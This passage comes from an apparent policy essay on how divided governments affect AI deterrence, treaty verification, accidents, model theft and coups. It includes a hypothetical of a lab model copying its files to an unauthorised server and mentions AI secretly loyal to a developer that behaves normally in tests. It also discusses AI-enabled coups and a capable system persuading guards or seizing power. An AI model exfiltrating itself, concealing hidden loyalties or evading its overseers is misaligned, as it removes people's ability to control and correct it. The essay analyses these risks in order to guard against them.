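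Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that their proposals, such as inspections and agreed escalation steps, would reduce the danger. They also think there would be time to react. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, and they say most projections have it taking months to years to produce superintelligence.

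This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but a weaker defence of the original claim that deterrence already describes great-power relations, because that claim requires states to see well enough today.

Both sides of this exchange mostly treat a country as a single observer, but Arnold's own best example suggests otherwise. American policymakers said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, yet DeepSeek had published the model R1 was built on, with figures for its training cost, several weeks earlier. The information was on the internet, but it didn't get from the people who read it to the people in charge. A divided state will miss more projects than its spying capacity implies, which makes sabotage less likely and an unnoticed bid for superintelligence more likely.

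Governments can also see a threat where there is none. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. This is one incident, known from journalism, and it did not involve data centres, but it suggests that a single analyst's mistake can take a government a long way towards using force before another part of that government catches it.

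A rival's internal division is sometimes a reason not to attack it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that China's leaders may doubt whether Washington could control and use a system that an American company had built. They might be content to let the Americans build it first, then copy it and put it to better use. In that case visible quarrels between the Pentagon and its suppliers would lower the risk of a Chinese attack. The same quarrels would raise the risk if Beijing feared a runaway system more than American power, since a government that can't control a company probably can't control the company's system either.

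Mixed signals do the most damage to threats. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect that Washington might take a Chinese threat for a bluff. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might not dare to carry out its threat. They also doubt that AI has a clear red line on which to base a threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats often work. For example, nobody has announced exactly which cyberattack on the American power grid would bring retaliation, yet no rival has taken the grid down.

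A leader who is deliberately vague still sends one message, but a divided government can send conflicting ones. If the foreign ministry objects only to fully automated research, while generals talk about destroying any data centre above a certain size, a rival can believe whichever message suits it or conclude that neither speaker has the leader's backing. This kind of division raises the risk that one side will cross a line without knowing that the other was serious about it.

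Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect security agencies to hesitate over sabotage. They write that a cyber command "does not need much excuse to develop attacks against AI data centers", since preparing disruptions is its job. They mean this as evidence that states will be able to act, but it also means that several units may have working malware inside a rival's data centres before any leader has decided whether to use it. If five units can each attack alone, a small chance of error in each adds up to a larger chance that at least one attacks by mistake, as in the formula for the unilateralist's curse. Hendrycks and colleagues do not discuss unauthorised sabotage in their account of MAIM.

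The target would find such an attack hard to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because a project that keeps breaking down is delayed whoever is responsible. They also say that states can use early sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. The first claim seems right, but a warning works only if the target knows who sent it. If engineers find a corrupted training run, they may not know whether a foreign leader ordered it, a foreign unit acted alone, or their own staff made a mistake.

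Internal division can also stop a state from attacking when its leader wants to. An intelligence service that has spent years getting into a laboratory's network loses its access once another agency uses that access to break something. In 2008, according to a Washington Post report two years later, American military hackers shut down an online forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia had set up to watch extremists. They did so over the CIA's objections, and the attack also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. A spy agency with a source inside a superintelligence project might fight harder, and it would have a reasonable case, because the attack would cut off its own government's intelligence on the project.

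Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would rest on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable. The change would make unauthorised attacks less likely, because a handful of officers can run a cyber operation, but in most countries they can't launch a missile at a foreign data centre without many other people noticing. Hardening data centres would probably lead to fewer but more severe attacks.

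Once threatened, the target state has to stop its project. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still push a rival towards slower and less alarming methods, and force it to spend money on protection. Both arguments assume that a leader who decides to stop can do so. But the laboratory might belong to a company that challenges the order in court, or to a military that keeps asking for extensions, as Biopreparat's managers did.

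A rival can't tell from outside whether a training run continued because the leader refused to stop it or because the laboratory didn't obey the order in time. If the leader gives in to a threat and orders a halt 70% of the time, and the laboratory obeys in time in 60% of those cases, the run continues 58% of the time. In nearly half of those cases (28 out of 58), the leader had ordered a halt. A rival that treats the country as a unified agent will read every continued run as defiance and turn to harsher measures, when offering technical help or a few more weeks might work better.

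Domestic politics adds to the difficulty. Wildeford and Delaney think opponents could portray a president who negotiated under threat as giving in to blackmail, even if a settlement was in the country's interest. They add that anti-war feeling might push a president into a settlement that was not in the country's interest.

### Treaties that one agency breaks

By September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Even if two leaders sincerely agreed to hold back, one agency on the other side might still cheat, with probability q.

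If mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, being cheated is worth −20 and racing is worth 0, restraint pays only if

10(1 − q) − 20q ≥ 0,

so q must not exceed one third. The other leader's sincerity doesn't appear in the formula. A trustworthy leader with a 40% chance of a cheating agency is a worse partner than a slippery one who would cheat 30% of the time but has everybody under control.

The limit falls as the stakes or the number of agencies increases. If being cheated is worth −100, which may be closer to how a government would see a rival with superintelligence, q must not exceed 9%. With the original payoffs and ten agencies that could each cheat independently, each one's chance of cheating must not exceed about 4%.

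Verification relaxes the limit by catching some cheating in time. If a state that discovers a violation early can go back to racing and get 0 instead of −20, an agreement with q at 50% is still worthwhile as long as inspectors catch at least half of the violations. But they would have to look in different places than if they distrusted only the leader. Diplomats may not know about the cheating, so inspectors need records from the machines themselves.

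Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a possible scheme in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that are hard to alter undetected. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask to visit when the two didn't match. In a divided state, the scheme would also have to cover the defence ministry's and intelligence services' classified computers, which each government would least like foreigners to see.

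Daley worries that access which reassures one side also exposes the other side's secrets. Limiting access protects the secrets but leaves doubts, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand more access. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military systems recognisable, and that companies be able to profit from complying. That incentive would at least make companies less likely to evade a deal between governments.

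Daley's main historical example also shows how a divided government can confuse a negotiation. In early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Khrushchev had written to Kennedy in December 1962 that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet official that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean remembered saying eight to ten. Whoever was right, Khrushchev thought he had met an American offer and that Washington had then asked for more inspections.

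Local officials are another source of cheating. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton into monitors. The problem eased after the central government sent its own inspection teams, which bypassed the local authorities. Officials in a city whose best-known company is an AI laboratory would have similar reasons to delay an inspection or alter records.

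A laboratory could also evade a treaty's limit without breaking its letter. If the limit is 10<sup>26</sup> operations per training run, the laboratory could train a model in three runs of 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>, each continuing from the last, and use 2.7 times the permitted amount. The rule therefore has to count all the computation used to produce a model, wherever it took place. Inspectors could also compare a region's electricity use with the computing it reports, since a local official can't easily falsify both.

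The United States might evade an AI treaty openly, through legislation. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and the law Congress passed the next year to implement it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The law also barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably worry that Congress would weaken an AI treaty in the same way.

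Division also gives a treaty supporters inside the governments bound by it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one far inland, near Krasnoyarsk, and said it was for tracking objects in space. American satellites found it in 1983. In October 1989 Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, told the Soviet parliament that the station, which was the size of an Egyptian pyramid, had been an open violation of the treaty, and that the leadership had taken four years to learn the truth. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

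The Foreign Ministry had much less success against Biopreparat. One likely reason is that everyone could see the radar, so the military couldn't deny it existed, whereas a germ laboratory looks like a vaccine plant. Foreign evidence strengthens officials who already want their country to comply. Such evidence is easier to get for large data centres, which are hard to hide, than for algorithms.

A treaty can deliberately create officials with a stake in the agreement by requiring each country to set up an inspectorate whose budget depends on it. If agencies would otherwise cheat 40% of the time and the inspectorate stops four in ten attempts, the rate of cheating, q, falls to 24%, which is below the limit of one third.

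If governments are treated leniently when an agency cheats without their knowledge, a leader who ordered the cheating can blame an agency. Shevardnadze's claim that the Soviet leadership took four years to learn the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar may have been partly such an excuse. A treaty could make leniency conditional on what the leader does next, such as admitting inspectors within a fixed number of days and closing the site. This would also show whether the leader is able to close it.

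Smaller agreements can survive more cheating. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits on development fail. If each side gains 2 from such a project when the other side's agencies share their results and loses 1 when they withhold them, the project is worth doing as long as q, the probability that they withhold them, is no more than two thirds.

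## Effects of internal division on accidents, theft and seizures of power

A state-led AI programme can go badly wrong even if the leaders of rival governments do nothing. Its staff might lose control of a system, a hacker might steal it, or the officials in charge might use it to take over their own country.

### Why careful organisations have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are. These technologies are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody expected. They are also tightly coupled, so a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

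On 28 March 1979, some pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. Their instruments suggested that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

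A similar valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in September 1977. Bert Dunn, an engineer at the company that designed both reactors, warned in February 1978 that operators might turn off the emergency cooling too early. His memo went to the department that dealt with customers. Managers there had technical questions about the instructions he proposed, and they were still waiting for an answer when the accident happened 13 months after his warning. Everyone involved wanted to avoid a meltdown, so the problem was poor information sharing rather than conflicting goals.

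High reliability theory gives more reason for hope. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at Berkeley, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found that leaders put safety first, staff trained constantly, people and equipment had backups, and junior staff could stop work. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck can halt a landing.

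*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that these findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. AI laboratories also lack the repetition that an aircraft carrier's crew gets from practising the same landing thousands of times, because they train each frontier model only once. Leveson, a systems engineer, is nevertheless more confident than Perrow that good design can prevent such accidents.

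### Sagan against Waltz

Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety*. The absence of accidental nuclear war fits high reliability theory, but the many close calls he found, including those of October 1962, fit normal accident theory. His summary of the research, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons for pessimism. Backups often share a hidden weakness, failures spread quickly, and people's parochial interests stop them from learning from close calls. For example, an agency that admits to a close call gives its rivals an argument for taking over its work.

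Waltz and Sagan, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, disagree about whether the world would be safer if more countries had the bomb. Kenneth Waltz thinks it might be. He argues that anyone can see how terrible a nuclear war would be, so leaders don't need to be especially rational to avoid one, only sensitive to costs. They don't need a large and complicated arsenal either, since "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one", as quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*

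In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan lists three requirements for stable deterrence. No state may attack a rival that is still building its first weapons, both sides must have forces that can survive an attack, and nobody may set off a weapon by accident or without permission. Waltz expects new nuclear states to meet these requirements because it is in their interest. Sagan replies that military organisations control the weapons, and that their routines and interests may differ from those of the country. He treats the United States as a hard test of his view because it has a professional military under strong civilian control. If its organisations have these problems, other countries' organisations probably have worse ones.

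Sagan has the better argument about accidents. Fear of catastrophe affects leaders' decisions, but accidents can start with failures nobody chose, such as a stuck valve. Waltz's best evidence is that more than 80 years have passed without an accidental nuclear war. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even if the risk were 1% a year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through 81 years without one.

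Waltz's reasons for optimism also apply poorly to AI. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all, so a leader can't picture it as easily as a destroyed city. There may be no AI equivalent of a small, simple arsenal, because the largest training runs tend to produce the most capable models. Waltz also thought, according to Arms Control Wonk (2009), that nuclear weapons would probably not spread faster than their new owners could adjust, but AI companies replace their best models every few months.

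### A warning that goes nowhere

Suppose a model in a secret government laboratory copies some of its files to a server it had no permission to use, and an engineer reports this. The laboratory's security officer withholds the server's records because they would reveal the project's location, so the overseer, an inspector with a staff of six, gets only a one-page summary about a network fault. The inspector asks for the records, but the laboratory takes three weeks to approve the request, and by then the training run has been over for a week.

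Meanwhile, an intelligence agency has seen the same behaviour in its own model and knows that it isn't a network fault. Its officials keep quiet because a warning would reveal that they have such a model. If they spoke up, the laboratory's director might assume that they wanted to take over the project. Nobody in this story has lied or broken the rules on secrecy.

Something similar happened at NASA in January 2003, without the secrecy. A piece of foam hit the wing of the space shuttle *Columbia* during its launch. NASA engineers wanted the Defense Department to take pictures of the damage, and the Air Force had started work on a request when a NASA manager cancelled it because she could not find anyone with an official requirement for the pictures. The shuttle broke up on its return and all seven astronauts died, though pictures might not have saved them.

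A second body was a much more effective check on American nuclear weapons in Europe. In December 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At a German base they saw aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a single young American soldier. The weapons laboratories then developed an electronic lock, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe, although some officers feared that a lock would fail when they needed the bomb. The committee succeeded partly because its members could inspect the bases themselves, had an expert with them, and had no stake in the existing arrangements, whereas the inspector in the invented case had only a summary.

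Division can also make people more willing to report mistakes. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report near misses to NASA, because they were reluctant to report them to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licences. An AI programme could likewise have its engineers report close calls to an agency that has no control over their careers or their laboratory's budget.

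Adding a second agency also has dangers, which Sagan explored in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could have the same weakness as the existing ones, that each guard might do less because others were also on watch, and that managers who felt safer might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three warnings, including the one about shared weakness.

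Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, adds that extra guards might feel less like valued members of a team, and cites some evidence of such problems at American plants. But he points out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no benefit.

The same effects could be large for AI testing. Suppose one agency catches 80% of dangerous flaws, and a second agency with different tests catches 60% of those that remain. Together they catch 92%. If each relaxes because the other exists, so that the first catches half of the flaws and the second catches half of the rest, they catch 75%, which is worse than one diligent agency. And if the leader responds to the 92% catch rate by allowing three times as many risky training runs, the number of missed flaws is a fifth higher than it was with one agency.

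A second agency is most useful if it uses different methods, sees the original records and doesn't know what the first agency concluded. Two agencies that use the same AI model to read a laboratory's records may miss the same things.

### More places to steal from

An agency with its own copy of a model can test it independently, but each copy also gives thieves another place to steal the model from. Thieves need to get past only the agency with the weakest security, so if four agencies protect their copies to RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) and a fifth protects its copy only to SL2, the model effectively has SL2 protection.

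American agencies have lost valuable software. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools, and the CIA found out only the next year, when WikiLeaks began publishing them. An internal review found that his unit had put building tools ahead of protecting them, and that its network lacked monitoring the CIA used elsewhere. The NSA separately lost some of its own tools, and in May 2017 North Korean hackers used one in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Having two agencies with such tools gave thieves two sets of employees and networks to try, though a single agency could also have lost both collections.

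Warnings about theft can also stall. On 25 September 2015 an FBI agent told a contractor who ran the Democratic National Committee's computer network about suspicious activity on it, and used a nickname for hackers linked to the Russian government. The agent called again in October, November and December. The contractor did not find unusual activity until 28 April 2016, according to the timeline in CrowdStrike (2020). The security company CrowdStrike then investigated and found two groups of Russian hackers in the network.

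### Two services and one password

Two Russian hacking groups, which CrowdStrike calls Cozy Bear and Fancy Bear, broke into the DNC's network separately. Cozy Bear, which Western governments later linked to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had been there since the summer of 2015. Fancy Bear, which belongs to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, broke in during April 2016. The groups compromised the same systems and stole identical login details, yet CrowdStrike saw no sign that they worked together or that either knew about the other. Its investigators thought Western agencies would almost never hack the same target without coordinating, because one agency's operation could expose the other's.

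The investigators could see only what happened on the network, so they can't rule out coordination in Moscow. The groups may also have had different jobs, with Cozy Bear quietly collecting information and the GRU's Fancy Bear stealing documents to publish. Still, the intruders were detected because a hacker had opened several users' stores of passwords, which no real employee would do. If this was Fancy Bear, as the timing suggests, Cozy Bear lost access it had held for most of a year because of the other group's actions.

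Rivalry between intelligence services can nevertheless help a state steal an AI model from a well-protected laboratory. Suppose each service has a 20% chance of getting into the laboratory, and defenders then have a 30% chance of catching it before it steals the model. A single service succeeds 14% of the time. If two services try independently, and defenders who find one intruder always remove both, at least one succeeds 24% of the time. If the laboratory is poorly protected and each service has a 90% chance of getting in, a second service lowers the chance of success from 63% to 52%.

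### Hacking on speculation

In February 2024 somebody anonymously published internal files from i-Soon, one of the private companies that hack for the Chinese state. *Organization and methods of i-Soon APT units*, a report by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV), describes the files, which include employee lists, contract records and data from hacked telephone companies in Asia. Hiring a contractor had created another place from which the Chinese state's secrets could leak.

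The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) charges two police officers and eight people who worked for the company i-Soon. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities. They say that these bureaus sometimes acted independently of one another, and that i-Soon charged them about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

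The company's employees sometimes hacked a target on their own initiative and then looked for a bureau that wanted the data. In one case they broke into the email server of an American religious organisation and offered the ministries access. At least one customer was interested and gave them further directions. Dakota Cary, a consultant, says that government requirements drive a competitive market of hackers for hire (quoted in Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China's APT Menace*, 2024). The FBI (2025) adds that this market encourages indiscriminate hacking and lets the government deny involvement.

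Outsiders can also mistake one contractor for several government units. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connects the contractor I-SOON to RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP, which researchers had named as separate hacking groups. Counting hacking groups is therefore a poor way to count the parts of a state.

i-Soon was not especially formidable. In October 2017 its employees sent fake login links to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and failed. The next year a former employee tried the same trick on 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and one of its agencies. This failed partly because the agency asked for a second proof of identity besides a password. A laboratory that had bought SL5 protection because "China" was a threat would have stopped such attacks easily, and so would a much cheaper system.

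Neither case contradicts RAND's tiers. The error is treating every Chinese attack as the work of China's best hackers. A country's highest tier is a reasonable guide to the protection a top-priority target needs, but a poor guide to how many attacks to expect or how sophisticated most of them will be. A threat model should also record how many units in a country can attack without permission from above.

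The attacker's tier can also change during an operation. A contractor of modest skill might gain access to an AI laboratory and sell that access to an intelligence service with far better tools. A defender who had detected the contractor and judged them a minor criminal could then badly underestimate the service.

A stolen model also might not reach a national AI project. A provincial bureau might buy it and lack the chips to run it, or the contractor might sell it to a criminal group as well. If so, China's lead in the race would grow less than a unified-agent threat model predicts, and more people would have a dangerous AI model.

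### When disobedience protects a country

Disobedient officials can be dangerous, but they can also stop a leader from seizing power. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The soldiers moved slowly, and within about two and a half hours 190 legislators had entered the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some of the credit for the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

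Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is only 12%. If AI systems can do the work of 15 of them, only five need to obey, and the chance rises to 59%. Real commanders don't decide independently, since many will join whichever side they expect to win, but replacing people who might refuse should still help a plotter.

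In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this check. Even dictators have needed soldiers to fight for them and officials to run the government. If AI systems can do these jobs, a head of state, a general or the leader of an AI company could take power with very few human supporters.

Davidson and colleagues identify three sources of danger. First, AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader. An army of robots might accept any order from the president, for example. Second, AI systems could be secretly loyal. A developer might train a model to serve him while behaving normally in tests, and if that model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to systems the military later bought. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the best models and use them to plan, persuade and hack while nobody else has anything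 comparable. The proposed remedies include training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing models for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems.

A state with such systems could be more unified than any before it, because it would more easily pass the tests of common goals, shared information and faithful execution. Thousands of copies of one model would have much the same goals and could share information almost instantly. In the delegation model, an AI official would gain nothing by disobeying, since it has no career or budget of its own to defend, and its leader could record everything it did.

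A government whose officials are AI systems might be less able to make binding commitments, because its leader could change their instructions overnight. A leader who wants to break a treaty today has to persuade or replace officials who may object, and one of them may tell a journalist. Copies of one model would also make the same mistakes, so requiring several of them to approve an attack would add very little safety.

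All of this assumes that the AI does what its leader wants. A misaligned system would have its own goals, and threatening to dismiss it might have no effect. The leader could then have far less control, even with fewer disobedient humans to worry about.

### How likely is such a coup?

AI may be slow to replace soldiers because much of their work is physical. They guard buildings, arrest people and repair vehicles, and it could take years to build enough robots to do this. Surveillance and hacking need fewer machines, so AI might replace the officials who do them sooner. Someone plotting to seize power could also use AI to identify soldiers who were likely to refuse orders and keep them away from the capital.

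AI systems might also refuse orders. Katzke and Futerman compare this to wanting soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and argue that a superintelligence would need principles that override its operators' instructions. If a company chooses those principles, the military may see them as an outsider's veto over its operations, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's contract. If the government chooses them, the people most able to attempt a coup may also be able to remove them. An independent audit of the principles and later changes to the model would help with either problem.

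A plotter would also have to keep the AI systems under control. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it makes a reckless plotter's attempt more dangerous.

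Divided states can still have coups. Many coup plotters have been soldiers, so coups often start in an armed service with its own goals. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied leaders who protect themselves with a counterweight to the army, such as a separate presidential guard. She found that counterweights make coups more likely to fail but don't deter attempts, and that creating a new one can provoke coup attempts by officers who fear losing power. Giving each security agency its own AI project might have the same mixed effect.

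### One project or several

Governments face the question of division when they decide whether to merge their country's leading AI projects. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes that the overall effect of a merger is very unclear but probably harmful, because it would concentrate power.

A single project would have no domestic competitor, so it would have less reason to neglect safety to get ahead. Forethought thinks this benefit may be small, since teams inside the project could still race each other and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have a reason to look for faults in each other's models, and some publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

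Combining all the chips in one project might give the United States a larger lead over China, and so more time to pause when the technology became dangerous. But the project might be slow and bureaucratic, and China might merge its own projects in response. A president who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. But foreign intelligence services would try harder to break in, and perhaps earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought suspects that merging might do more to protect models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to try.

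The strongest argument against merging AI projects is that it would raise the risk of a coup. When there are several projects, engineers at one have the expertise and motive to expose a rival that has trained secret loyalties into its model. A single project would also work more closely with the president. Its founders could set up checks and balances, but those would be government policies, which a later leader could abandon more easily than companies that have to compete could abandon competition.

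This argument assumes that the projects are independent. If three companies use the same government data centres, depend on the same military contracts and train their models with help from the same AI system, a plotter may need to control only what they share. Each extra project also adds to the chance that someone builds a system nobody can control, so the case for several projects is weaker if loss of control is a greater danger than a coup.

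A compromise would be to divide the work instead of duplicating it. One tightly guarded project could carry out the largest training runs but have no right to sell or otherwise use the resulting models. Several companies could then adapt the models for different customers, while a separate agency tested them. Sagan similarly suggested that states store nuclear weapons in pieces, away from their missiles and aircraft, with civilian organisations in charge of the warheads. Dividing AI work in this way would limit the number of risky training runs while leaving several groups able to notice abuse.

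Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) goes further and considers a project run jointly by several governments. Foreign staff would make it harder for one country's leader to capture the project secretly, though the governments might disagree about when to stop a training run. Any such arrangement could also fail if the project succeeds in building a sufficiently capable AI system. Unlike a warhead stored apart from its missile, the system might be able to persuade guards, and it might help the project's managers get around every rule that separated them from power.
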